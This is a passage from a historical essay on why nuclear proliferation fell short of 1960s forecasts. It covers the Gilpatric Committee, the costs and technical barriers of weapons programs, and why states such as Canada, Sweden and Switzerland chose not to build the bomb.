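On January 21, 1965, the committee told Johnson that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return." It said an Indian or Japanese decision to build the bomb would probably lead to similar decisions in Pakistan, Israel and Egypt, and after that it would be unrealistic to expect West Germany and other European countries to hold back. Like Kennedy's forecast, the committee's was conditional. It predicted that the number of countries with weapons programs would rise at an accelerating rate, "possibly beginning within a matter of months," unless the United States acted soon.

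The members recommended that the United States seek a worldwide nonproliferation treaty, a ban on all nuclear tests, and nuclear-free zones in Latin America and Africa. They said it should pursue the treaty without waiting for agreement on a NATO nuclear force.

The committee also wanted Washington to press individual countries. It suggested offering India assurances of American action after a nuclear attack, support for a larger role in the United Nations, and scientific projects that would bring prestige, in return for a promise not to build nuclear weapons. If India built them anyway, Washington should reconsider its aid. Japan would get a firmer American defense commitment. If Israel built a bomb, it would lose American assurances against being overrun by Egypt. The committee also wanted the government to prepare economic penalties that the president could impose quickly and that would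 be strong enough to reverse a decision to build.

Finally, the members said the United States should set an example, because they doubted that other countries would go without nuclear weapons indefinitely while the superpowers raced each other. They proposed that both superpowers stop making fissile material for weapons, cut their missiles and bombers by about 30 percent, and stop building new launchers for long-range and anti-ballistic missiles for eighteen to twenty-four months.

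The report was unanimous, even though McCloy had written to Gilpatric two weeks earlier that giving up the multilateral force would be at least as risky as the spread of nuclear weapons. He could sign because the report left the issue open, as the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1965) notes. Some members thought such a force might be essential to keep the Germans from building a bomb, while others preferred closer consultation or more emphasis on German reunification.

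### Secrecy, and the turn to a treaty

Rusk's opposition helped keep the report secret. On the day the committee met Johnson, Bundy told the president that Rusk had "real doubts" about the recommendations and that there would therefore be no public discussion for the time being. The State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes his memorandum. Two days later, Bundy sent the report to a few senior officials with Johnson's order not to show it to anyone else without his approval. He attached a draft presidential directive to carry out the recommendations, but Johnson never issued it. In July, Rusk told the West German ambassador that Washington did not intend to publish the report or share it with other governments, according to a record at the National Security Archive.

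Because the committee's forecast was secret, it could help prevent the proliferation it predicted only through what its few readers did. It could not rally voters or frighten foreign governments into signing a treaty, but it also could not convince those governments that everyone else was about to build a bomb.

The public pressure came from Robert Kennedy, the late president's brother and by then a senator. On June 23, 1965, he used his first major Senate speech to call for action against the spread of nuclear weapons, including a treaty. Five days later Johnson ordered the arms control agency to draw up a program to prevent proliferation. The dates alone don't show that the speech prompted the order. Johnson's choice of agency mattered because the arms control agency agreed with the committee. Miller reports that Johnson and Bundy revised the order to give the agency a larger role.

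The multilateral force was in trouble before the committee reported. In December 1964, a month earlier, Johnson had told officials not to press the allies for a binding agreement. By November 1965 West Germany's leaders sensed that the plan was unlikely to go ahead, and Bundy told Johnson that a nonproliferation treaty might be possible. In 1966 the United States persuaded West Germany to accept a larger part in NATO's nuclear planning instead of the force, and let Moscow know that it would compromise.

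Concern about India was the main reason for the final push for the treaty. In June 1966 McNamara cited growing pressure there for a bomb when he urged Rusk to reconsider the American position on the treaty. Johnson told the National Security Council that if India built one, others "would undoubtedly follow." Even Ball, who had argued for the multilateral force in 1964, warned of a chain reaction. In September Rusk told Gromyko that they had to act "before the horse escaped the stable." The two governments reached a tentative agreement by the end of the year, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968.

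### How much credit the committee deserves

Francis Gavin, in *Blasts from the Past* (2004), did most to revive interest in the committee. He thinks its recommendations helped transform American policy and pave the way for the treaty. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center research group, makes a stronger claim in *The Gilpatric Committee Report* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). He calls the committee's report the most important American government report on nuclear matters to have received so little notice, and writes that its proposals led to both the treaty and the strategic arms talks with Moscow. But his evidence is mainly that the proposals resemble what came later. They would also resemble it if McNamara and the arms control agency had pushed the same ideas through without a committee.

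According to Miller's summary of the research, Johnson accepted the report's conclusions in practice, if not in his statements, although the secrecy and the unissued directive suggest otherwise. In a 2006 reassessment, Brands finds that from June 1965 onward, American policy "bore a close resemblance to the basic tenets" of the report. This supports Gavin on the direction of policy, but it doesn't show that the report influenced it. Brands also argues that McNamara's briefing decided the committee's position. If so, the committee was partly passing on a view that a cabinet member already held.

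There is some evidence that the report mattered less. The National Security Archive notes that George Bunn, who helped negotiate the treaty, didn't mention the report in his history of the negotiations, though that may only be because few people had seen it. Johnson had also cut off help to France's nuclear program in April 1964, six months before the Chinese test.

The report probably strengthened a policy change that had already started. But whether the forecast defeated itself depends less on whether this committee changed policy than on whether the fear of a chain reaction did.

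### Whether fear drove the policy

The first condition is met. By 1966 Johnson, McNamara, Foster, Ball and Rusk had all warned that one country's bomb could lead others to build their own, and they had the power to act.

It is harder to be sure that they acted because of this fear. Biggs warns that people can state a belief to rationalize something they wanted to do anyway, and Miller discusses two other motives. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the superpowers wanted to keep their allies dependent, having seen France and China become more independent once they had the bomb. Dane Swango argues that the treaty was a fair-looking cover for stopping West Germany and India in particular.

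Miller replies that American leaders had long known the disadvantages of a nuclear-armed ally and had still been willing to share weapons. He argues that their policy changed when they stopped believing that proliferation could be contained, and that India worried them largely because of which countries might follow it. The documents support him fairly well. Officials cited the risk of a chain reaction in secret papers to one another, where they had less need for a respectable excuse, and Ball cited it even though it undercut a plan he had championed. But the multilateral force was also failing because its intended members had lost interest, so fear of proliferation was not the only thing that made a treaty possible.

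### Whether the effort worked

Three of the six countries in the committee's chain later built the bomb: India, Israel and Pakistan. The United States put pressure on at least two of them. By November 1964 Foster had already proposed confidential security assurances for India and joint projects to showcase Indian science. In July 1966 American officials told Israel that if it went nuclear instead of accepting international safeguards, it should "forget US support." Israel probably had a weapon within a year. American efforts may have helped delay India's test but didn't prevent it.

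The alarm may have helped keep Japan, West Germany and Egypt from building the bomb. *Nuclear Dominoes: A Self-Defeating Prophecy?* (Miller, 2014) argues that only India built an arsenal in response to China's test, in significant part because the United States saw the danger and worked to stop other states. Japan is the clearest candidate because the United States strengthened its security assurances to it in 1965 and 1966.

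But in slides for a 2015 talk, Miller gives the largest role in the later decline in proliferation to a credible threat of sanctions that the United States established in the 1970s, not to the effort of the 1960s. The committee had asked for ready-made economic penalties in 1965, so on his account one of its most useful ideas took about a decade to become effective.

### What would have happened anyway

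In June 1963, before any of this effort, the intelligence agencies predicted that nuclear weapons would not spread widely over the next ten years. If they were right, the alarm had little to prevent. They had also considered a Chinese test, and thought that it probably wouldn't lead India to start a weapons program and that Japan would be more reluctant than most countries to start one.

However, the agencies had called the restraints on most candidates self-imposed, so those restraints could disappear. India lost one when Nehru died in May 1964. That October, after the Chinese test, the agencies put the odds that India would decide to build a bomb at better than even. This weakens the objection considerably for India, even though the decision took far longer than the agencies expected.

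The alarm explains less about the countries that actually held back. Foster, who was as worried as anyone, wrote in November 1964 that most Japanese people had a deep emotional abhorrence of nuclear weapons. He advised doing nothing about Sweden for the moment, to avoid stirring up the issue. In 1966 the agencies judged that West Germany would almost certainly not start a weapons program, and the American embassy in Bonn agreed, barring a radical change such as a reversal of American security policy toward Western Europe. American protection was a large part of the reason for West Germany's restraint, but it was much older than the alarm. Egypt gave up after its defeat in the 1967 war.

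Skeptics doubt that the chain reaction was ever likely. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that none followed in the Middle East after Israel got the bomb. It also worries that predicting an unavoidable spread could be self-fulfilling, because such predictions give other governments an excuse to build the bomb too.

The comparison also depends on what the United States would have done without the alarm. If it had kept opposing proliferation only when that was easy, most of the countries that abstained would probably have abstained anyway. But some senior officials were seriously considering nuclear weapons for India, or a stockpile in Asia for allies to draw on. The case that the forecast defeated itself is stronger if the United States would otherwise have adopted such a plan, because fear of a chain reaction helped persuade it not to.

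Even then, the alarm can explain only part of the gap between Kennedy's figures and what happened. Five states had tested a weapon by the time the committee reported. If all six countries in its chain had also built one, there would have been eleven nuclear-armed states, four fewer than the lower end of Kennedy's range for the 1970s. Three of the six did build one, so the alarm can have stopped at most three of the countries it named.

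## Cost and technical difficulty

The bomb was too expensive or too hard to build for some countries, but not for most of the ones that worried forecasters in the early 1960s, so cost and technical difficulty explain only part of the shortfall.

### The price of a bomb and the price of a force

In June 1963 the American intelligence agencies attached a cost annex to the CIA estimate that predicted little proliferation. They estimated that a minimal program, able to make one or two small plutonium bombs a year that existing aircraft could carry, would cost $140 to $180 million up to the first test. The National Security Archive converted the upper figure to a bit under $1 billion in 2005 dollars. American consumer prices are now a little over ten times their 1963 level, so the range is roughly $1.4 to $1.8 billion in today's money.

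| Item | Cost in 1963 | Roughly, today |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal program, up to the first test | $140–180 million | $1.4–1.8 billion |
| Each later year, for one or two bombs | $20–30 million | $200–300 million |
| Larger program, up to the first test | $600–700 million | $6–7 billion |
| Each later year, for 15 to 30 bombs | $70–100 million | $0.7–1 billion |
| France's 50 planned nuclear bombers, with tankers | about $500 million | $5 billion |
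| France's three planned missile submarines, without warheads | $1.5–2 billion | $15–20 billion |
| France's whole strike force, each year from 1967 to 1970 | $2–3 billion | $20–30 billion |

A country that ran the minimal program for ten years after its first test would spend $340 to $480 million in 1963 dollars and have ten to twenty bombs. Ten years of the larger program would cost $1.3 to $1.7 billion and produce 150 to 300. That is about fifteen times as many bombs for less than four times the money, so the cost per bomb falls as a program grows. Delivering the bombs against a serious opponent is the expensive part. Three French submarines would cost at least as much as a decade of the larger program.

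The agencies expected France's strike force to take 15 to 20 percent of its defense spending in 1960–1962, 25 to 35 percent in 1963–1966, and 40 to 60 percent in 1967–1970. By then, they expected it to absorb 3 to 4 percent of national output. The minimal program would have cost France a total of well under 1 percent of one year's output. About half of that money was for basic research facilities, and many countries were already paying for some of those. More than a hundred reactors, most of them small research reactors, were running or under construction in states without the bomb.

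So the cost depended on what a government wanted the bomb for. The agencies thought France would accept nothing less than a force that could help deter the Soviet Union, while Israel, with more limited aims, could accept a more limited capability. They also thought a country without an industrial base would need considerable foreign help however much it spent. Among countries that had one, they expected political determination to matter more than wealth or skill.

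### Knowledge was not the barrier

In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, set out to learn whether a country could design a bomb without access to secrets. It assigned the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use only published literature and unclassified technical support, including computing. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could reveal an answer through a facial expression.

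The laboratory expected the "Nth Country Experiment" to last a year, but it took three. It ended in 1967 with a design that a Livermore weapons designer told the participants would have worked. The government first released the summary report in the 1990s, but it drew wide attention only in 2003, when the National Security Archive publicized it. Wellerstein (2012) writes in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* that an official study from more than thirty years earlier had found essentially no secrets left in weapon design.

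The National Security Archive describes several limits to that result. The three physicists were in the top quarter of new American PhDs in their field, and the Livermore official who introduced their briefings doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. They also didn't build anything, and making a weapon takes practical skills that people learn mostly by working alongside others who have them. Above all, the physicists didn't have to produce any fissile material, which remains the biggest obstacle.

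### Who could make the material

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, counted the countries that got past that obstacle. They looked for every plant built between 1939 and 2012 to enrich uranium or to extract plutonium by reprocessing spent reactor fuel. They found 241, in the thirty-one countries that, as mentioned earlier, had the capacity to build a bomb.

A single plant is enough for a country to be counted among the thirty-one, and about 40 percent of the plants were laboratory-sized. Yugoslavia is included although it could separate only small amounts of plutonium. So fewer than thirty-one countries could have built a bomb quickly. Still, twenty-two of the thirty-one built plants that had some military purpose or involved the military, and at least twelve of those never acquired the bomb.

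The number of countries operating such plants has also been fairly steady since the early 1970s, with a peak of twenty-two in 1987. If the technology became much easier to master after that, few additional countries took advantage of it. The number could rise for reasons unrelated to weapons. According to RSIS (2026), some countries are considering their own enrichment plants to protect against disruptions in reactor fuel supplies, since Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity.

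### Later programs did worse

In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries would have little difficulty building nuclear bombs. If he had been right, later programs should have been faster and more successful than early ones, but Hymans found in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that they were slower and less successful.

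Hymans counts seventeen dedicated projects, in which a country's top leaders had decided to get the bomb and weren't just exploring the option. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three succeeded, in about seventeen years on average, and six failed. Hymans left the outcome of the tenth, Iran's, open, and Iran still has no bomb.

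The fall in the success rate is more convincing than the rise in the average time, which rests on three countries. South Africa took about five years, Pakistan eighteen and North Korea twenty-nine. The perfect early record also depends on which countries are counted. Hymans leaves out Nazi Germany, Sweden and Switzerland because he considers that they only dabbled, and adding them would give the early period some failures too. He acknowledges that all such lists are unreliable, but says the basic trends are the same in the others.

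He attributes the decline to bad management. Nuclear projects need large numbers of scientists and engineers to do careful work for years. They do it best, he argues, when they control their own work and feel that they are serving their country. In states with strong institutions, political leaders find it hard to meddle in technical decisions. In states dominated by one man, meddling is easy and officials expect it. The leader sets impossible deadlines or promotes flatterers, and the experts lose motivation. A leader who badly wants the bomb may interfere even more. Most early projects were in states with strong institutions, and most later ones were in states dominated by one man.

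China is an awkward case because Mao's government interfered with its experts, yet the country tested a bomb nine years after starting, three years ahead of its original target. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected its scientists. Two years after the test, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, during which China's nuclear submarine project suffered badly. Hymans thinks the bomb project would have suffered just as badly under a merely competent manager.

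His evidence that money wasn't the problem is stronger. Countries that failed had a considerably higher average income per person when they started than countries that succeeded. Most of the later starters also had experience running a research reactor, which the first three nuclear powers had lacked. Even rich countries can spend heavily on nuclear technology without result. In *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, Acton describes an American effort to develop a new enrichment method that ended in 1999 after twenty-seven years and more than $2 billion.

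Reviewers of Hymans's book accepted that there had been a slowdown and that management mattered, but some doubted his explanation of what causes bad management. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues 2013), Matthew Fuhrmann notes that the Soviet Union had the second-fastest project in history, though it was the kind of state Hymans expects to do badly. He also thinks Hymans dismisses leaders' motivation too quickly, because the United States was fighting a world war when it built the bomb, while Brazil's need for one shrank as its security improved. Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies, which unusual people or circumstances can overcome. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can credit a good manager with any success that the institutions don't explain.

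### Iraq before 1991

Iraq is Hymans's main example of failure. Its secret project began in the early 1980s, after Israel bombed a reactor that Iraq was building. Hymans puts the cost at roughly $1 billion over nearly a decade. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, estimate $5 to $10 billion, counting equipment and personnel. They also estimate that the project employed some 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Either amount would have paid for a minimal program, even after adjusting for inflation since 1963.

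Iraq got very little for the money it spent. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found no sign that it had made more than a few grams of weapons-usable material by its own processes. Hymans blames the regime's distrustful and domineering treatment of its scientists and its dependence on foreign suppliers who exploited it. Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* covers the Iraqi and Libyan programs. In *Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer*, a review of the book, Asmussen points out that both programs were well funded and had help from abroad.

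Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer in the roundtable, interprets Hymans's evidence differently. Saddam Hussein largely left his nuclear scientists alone until 1987, when his son-in-law took over, and they had made little progress by then. Kampani blames the lead scientist's authoritarian style, a shortage of skilled people and weak industry. He also asks why the same regime managed to produce missiles and chemical weapons. His objection weakens the case that Saddam's meddling was the main cause, but it doesn't rule out bad management, since the lead scientist was also a manager.

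It's also unclear how close Iraq was to building a bomb. The IAEA told the UN Security Council in 2003 that Iraq had been "at, or close to, the threshold of success" in some of its work on producing highly enriched uranium. Iraq had made major progress on the weapon but still faced significant hurdles. Davis and Kay thought it had been 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* suggests that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

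Hymans thinks such claims mistake a badly run program for an advanced one. He adds that Saddam invaded Kuwait without waiting for a bomb, which suggests he had given up on his scientists. But the project was only about nine years old when the war stopped it. China took nine years to build a bomb, India ten and Israel fifteen. If the Washington Institute is right, Iraq would have been slow by early standards but faster than Pakistan. So Iraq shows that money can't buy a bomb quickly, but the project might still have succeeded if left alone.

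Iraq also showed how much a state could hide. The IAEA was already inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear material but, by its own account, had no hard information about the secret program before the 1991 inspections.

### Kemp's case that the bomb became easy

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, has largely removed the technical barrier to building a bomb. He thinks nearly every state could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any material that exporters could withhold. Centrifuge plants are also very hard to detect.

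Kemp examined the history of about twenty centrifuge programs, along with once-secret American and British government studies. He and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier faded during the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and many of them, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. He says most countries seem content to have the capability in case they need it later. If he is right, a lack of technology can't explain why countries with centrifuges didn't build a weapon, and governments that want to prevent proliferation should pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

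Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's estimate that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year could cost as little as $20 million. Iraq spent at least fifty times as much on its whole program. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Kemp's covers neither the bomb nor years of failed experiments, but most of the difference is probably because Iraq did much worse than a competent team could have.

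Carlson (2022) disagrees that the barrier has gone, and calls the difficulty of developing enrichment and reprocessing "a major obstacle to nuclear proliferation." Iran's experience supports him. The country had been struggling with enrichment for nearly twenty-five years when Kampani wrote in 2013.

Kemp and Hymans agree that weak institutions can hold back a nuclear weapons program, but disagree about how often this happens. Kemp accepts that a state has to know how to run a research program, and that Libya's own institutions, and possibly Iraq's, held it back. But Kemp expects weak institutions to stop only a small subset of future programs, while Hymans expects them to slow or stop most programs in developing countries. Kemp's evidence is best for countries with strong institutions, such as Italy and Sweden, and Hymans's is best for countries like Libya. Both would say that the barrier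 for Japan, Sweden or Canada wasn't technical.

### Supplier controls and the leaks around them

In 1974, India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. Its members, now nearly fifty governments, agree to export listed equipment and materials only on certain conditions, such as international inspection, and to be especially cautious about exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. The guidelines aren't legally binding, so each government enforces them through its own export laws. After 1991, when inspectors saw how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its program, the group added a list of items with both civilian and nuclear uses.

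Kemp thinks governments rely on such controls too much. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he calls it "misguided" to believe that all but a few advanced countries need imports to build a bomb. The record is mixed. Twenty-seven of the thirty-one countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants had state-approved foreign help with at least one of them. But they built most of the 241 plants without it, so a country that had help with one plant didn't necessarily need it for the next.

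Governments have also helped each other get around the controls, or did so before any existed. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* lists Soviet help to China in the 1950s, later Chinese help to Pakistan, and a secret reactor that North Korea built in Syria. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig calls such help "sensitive nuclear assistance" when it involves fissile material, the plants to make it or the design of a weapon. He argues that it makes recipients more likely to get the bomb, and that states tend to offer it when it will cause more trouble for a common enemy than for themselves.

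The best-known leak was the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who took centrifuge designs from his work in the Netherlands in the 1970s. He used them, along with parts bought from foreign companies, to build up Pakistan's enrichment program. He later sold technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through middlemen in several countries. The network showed that a determined buyer could get around export controls for years.

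Of the states that bought from A. Q. Khan's network, only North Korea has built a bomb, and its first success came with plutonium, not the uranium that Khan's centrifuges were designed to enrich. Libya pursued the bomb for thirty-three years and gave up its program without building one. Iran has not built one either.

This fits Hymans's view that well-run projects gain a lot from foreign help, while badly run ones gain much less and may even be harmed by it. In his reply to the reviewers, he cites supporting statistical work by Alexander Montgomery. Fuhrmann is skeptical and thinks Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea and Syria would probably have done better with more trained people, which peaceful assistance could have provided. Three customers are too few to settle the matter, but their experience shows that buying equipment is much easier than making it work.

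Export controls can still slow a program even if they can't stop it. Kemp himself says technology barriers can make a state's internal weaknesses worse. A capable team that can't buy a part can make it or find a substitute, but a badly run program is more likely to get stuck or depend on dishonest suppliers, as Iraq's did. This would make export controls most useful against the regimes that governments have worried about most since the 1970s, and least useful against advanced industrial countries.

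### Which states cost explains

Cost and technical difficulty explain why most countries never seriously considered building the bomb. In 1963, a country without a substantial industrial base couldn't build one without outside help, however much it spent. But forecasters mostly knew this and chose their candidates from countries that could afford a bomb, so cost and difficulty explain little of the gap between the countries they listed and those that built one.

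Technical difficulty also helps explain why programs such as those in Libya, Yugoslavia and Iraq failed. But it had a limited effect on the total number of nuclear-armed states, because so few states tried to build the bomb. On Hymans's list, only thirteen countries had started a dedicated project by the end of the 1970s. Even if all of them had succeeded immediately, there would still have been two fewer nuclear-armed states than the low end of Kennedy's range for that decade.

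For richer countries, the cost of a usable force may have mattered more than the cost of a first bomb. Sweden or West Germany would have wanted a bomb mainly to deter the Soviet Union, so the French program was a better guide to their likely costs than the minimal one. Giving up 40 to 60 percent of the defense budget is a strong reason not to build a nuclear force, especially for a government already in doubt. But France was willing to pay, and West Germany and Japan could also have afforded a force.

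Cost does least to explain why the countries closest to a bomb didn't build one. Canada never did, although China and Pakistan built bombs while much poorer.

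## States that could build the bomb and chose not to

Of the thirty-one countries that developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons, twenty-one never built any. Bombing, sanctions or an ally's threats stopped some, and others had only a laboratory-sized plant. The remaining governments could have afforded to build a bomb, and nobody forced them to stop, but they decided against it or never seriously considered it.

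Restraint is hard to tell from coercion when an ally makes the bomb harder to build without ruling it out, as the United States did with Sweden. Restraint is also easy to confuse with inability, since a government that doesn't want a bomb has no reason to finish the plants needed to make one.

### Theories of why states want the bomb

When Scott Sagan (1996) wrote *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, most officials and scholars thought it obvious that states built the bomb if they faced a serious military threat they couldn't meet in any other way. Sagan calls this the security model. It predicts that a state with a nuclear-armed enemy will build its own bomb or, if it is too weak, rely on a nuclear-armed ally. A state that could build the bomb should abstain only if it faces no such threat or trusts a nuclear-armed ally to protect it. The model also predicts the kind of chain reaction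 that the Gilpatric Committee feared.

Sagan thinks scholars tested this model badly. They started from a decision to build and worked backward until they found a threat that "must" have caused it, and they explained decisions to abstain the same way. He also points out that if Soviet power and doubts about American protection led France to build the bomb, they should have had the same effect on West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, all of which abstained.

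In Sagan's domestic politics model, the bomb serves the interests of groups inside the state, such as nuclear scientists, parts of the military and politicians who want votes. A foreign threat gives them an opportunity to push for it. India is his strongest example. It started no crash program after China's test in 1964, and its officials argued about the bomb for years. When Indira Gandhi approved the 1974 test, she relied on a few advisers and scientists, and the defense minister reportedly learned of the final decision only ten days before the test. Her government had been deeply unpopular, and her support rose by a third in the month after the test. Under the model, a state holds back when the bomb's supporters lose the domestic political fight, but Sagan admits that no well-developed theory explains when that happens.

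His norms model treats the bomb as a symbol, somewhat like a national airline, which many governments want because they think a modern state should have one. Charles de Gaulle wanted a bomb largely so that France would still count as a great power. By the 1990s, after a quarter century of the NPT, a state that built the bomb would have looked more like North Korea than France. So the model predicts more restraint after the treaty than before it.

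A later reply to Sagan, *Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation*, accepts that domestic politics and norms matter but argues that security concerns shape both. This is probably often true but hard to test, because an enemy comes up in almost any domestic argument about the bomb.

In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, Etel Solingen (1994) argues that governing coalitions that open their economies to the world are more likely to accept nuclear restraint than inward-looking, nationalist ones. Banks and exporters need foreign markets and gain little from an expensive state nuclear program. Her later book *Nuclear Logics* compares nine cases in East Asia and the Middle East. Since the late 1960s, most East Asian states have forsworn the bomb, with North Korea as the exception, while most of the Middle Eastern cases have been suspected of seeking it, with Egypt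 as the exception. India fits her theory poorly, because it tested nuclear weapons in 1998, after seven years of opening its economy.

Before he studied how bad management made some weapons programs fail, Hymans wrote about why so few states tried to build the bomb. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), he argues that the decision to build it usually takes a leader who fears a foreign enemy and is proud enough to think the nation can stand up to it alone. Such leaders, whom he calls oppositional nationalists, are rare.

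Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) describes three ways norms influence governments. Some are persuaded that they shouldn't have the bomb, some conform because standing out would hurt them, and some want to resemble states they admire. John Mueller's *Atomic Obsession* (2010) argues more simply that nuclear weapons have cost their owners a great deal and done little for them, so most governments had no good reason to want any. If Mueller is right, most were never very tempted, contrary to Healey's assumption in 1960 that every able state would give in to temptation.

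### Canada and Australia

Canada took part in the wartime bomb project with the United States and Britain, and by 1947 it had a powerful research reactor running in Ontario. In December 1945 C. D. Howe, the minister in charge of atomic energy, told parliament that Canada had no intention of making atomic bombs, and no later government seriously reconsidered.

The NPT can't explain Canada's decision not to build a bomb, which came more than twenty years before the treaty existed. Canadian governments also didn't reject nuclear weapons altogether, since their forces had American warheads available from the end of 1963 until 1984. The domestic politics model also explains the decision poorly, because Canada had a strong nuclear establishment that developed and exported reactors without campaigning for a bomb.

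The security model explains Canada's restraint better. Soviet bombers would have had to cross Canada to reach the United States, so the Americans had to defend it for their own sake. Mueller's argument fits just as well, and he wrote about Canada's restraint as early as 1967. But Canada's case alone isn't enough to tell whether the bomb is of little use to most states or only to a state whose neighbor has to defend it.

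Australia came closer to wanting the bomb. In the late 1950s Robert Menzies's government explored getting nuclear weapons from Britain. China's nuclear test and Britain's military withdrawal from Southeast Asia then increased official interest in building an Australian bomb. John Gorton, who became prime minister in January 1968, was reluctant to join the NPT and backed a power reactor at Jervis Bay. Decades later he acknowledged that the reactor could also have helped Australia make a bomb.

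Gorton's government signed the treaty in February 1970. He lost power in March 1971, and his successor, William McMahon, shelved the reactor that year. Gough Whitlam's government ratified the treaty in January 1973.

The security model explains why Australia's interest in the bomb grew, but the American alliance had existed since 1951 and hadn't stopped it. Hymans's theory helps explain the timing, since Gorton was a nationalist who feared China and doubted American protection, and the project faded soon after he left office. But the project may also have faded because relations between the United States and China began to improve in 1971 and because the reactor was expensive.

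### The American umbrella and the two neutrals

The United States had promised to defend Canada, Australia, Japan, West Germany and Italy, so perhaps they relied on American nuclear weapons rather than doing without. This objection is harder to apply to Sweden and Switzerland, which were neutral, had reason to fear the Soviet Union, and had no formal promise of American protection.

*Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) reports that Sweden's military asked for a study of nuclear weapons within weeks of Hiroshima. From 1949, the defense research agency and a government-controlled company planned the civilian nuclear program so that it could also supply plutonium for weapons. Researchers designed a program to make 100 tactical weapons, and in 1954 the commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, publicly argued for them, mainly for use against an invasion.

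The most important decision-maker was Tage Erlander, prime minister from 1946 to 1969, who had studied physics and at first favored a Swedish bomb. His Social Democrats were split over it, and their women's federation strongly opposed it. In February 1956 he persuaded the party's board to postpone a decision. In July 1958 parliament funded research on protection against nuclear attack, which the agency also used as cover for studying weapon design. Erlander had begun to have doubts about the bomb by 1957, and in 1961 he told his foreign minister, Östen Undén, that it would make Sweden more vulnerable.

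Meanwhile, the Swedish public turned against building a bomb. In 1957, 40 percent favored it and 36 percent opposed it, but by 1965 only 17 percent were in favor and 69 percent were against. The armed services also lost enthusiasm. The air force feared losing its new fighter aircraft, and the other services feared that the air force would get most of the nuclear money. In 1965 the commander-in-chief called the bomb a political matter and asked only for research funds.

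The United States made it easier for Sweden to forgo the bomb and harder to build one. It sold enriched uranium cheaply on condition that buyers not use it for weapons, which made the reactors Sweden had planned to use for plutonium uneconomic. It also let Sweden buy and manufacture American missiles, and Sweden's dependence on them gave Washington leverage. Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968. Jonter (2010) concludes in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* that Sweden could by then have produced weapons within a few years. However, it still lacked a reprocessing plant and a secure supply of heavy water for its reactors.

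Domestic politics best explains why Sweden didn't build the bomb. Scientists and officers pushed for it, much as Sagan's model predicts, but they couldn't hold their coalition together. Norms mattered too, though Swedish opinion had turned before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. Hymans's focus on a leader's sense of the nation fits less well, because the same prime minister first supported the bomb and then opposed it. Cole, in *Atomic Bombast*, finds that Sweden made several decisions rather than one, for a mixture of international, domestic and cultural reasons.

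Some evidence suggests that Sweden also counted on Western protection. In a 1960 document, the US National Security Council said the United States should be prepared to help Sweden, as part of a NATO or United Nations response, if the Soviet bloc attacked only Sweden. Jonter finds no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government about this policy. But Swedish commanders seem to have sensed a change in the American attitude and concluded that the nuclear umbrella covered Sweden. Jonter thinks this made it easier for them and the Conservative Party to give up on the bomb.

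That belief helps explain why the bomb's supporters stopped fighting for it, but not why the women's federation and some churches and unions campaigned against it, or why Erlander had doubts in 1957. The document also promised help, which is weaker than a promise to use nuclear weapons.

Switzerland had even less reason to count on an American promise. In July 1958 its government declared that the army needed nuclear weapons to defend the country's independence and ordered further study. Voters rejected a ban on such weapons in 1962 by almost two to one, and the next year they rejected a proposal to require a referendum before the army could acquire them. Switzerland signed the NPT in 1969 but didn't ratify it until 1977, and a small official committee on the nuclear option lasted until 1988.

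Public opposition therefore can't explain Swiss restraint as it helps explain Sweden's, but cost may. In 1964 a scandal over the soaring cost of Mirage fighters, a possible carrier for nuclear bombs, made it hard to win support for another expensive weapons program. The treaty also gave the government a reason to stop. But Switzerland is a weaker case of restraint than Sweden because it never built the plants to make its own fissile material.

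Geography gave Switzerland some protection even without a promise of defense. A Soviet army would have had to come through Austria or West Germany, so the Swiss mainly needed the United States to defend West Germany. In that loose sense, the umbrella covered both neutral countries. But NATO already existed in the 1950s, when both were seriously considering the bomb, so its existence alone can't explain why they later gave up the idea.

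### Japan, the state that kept the option

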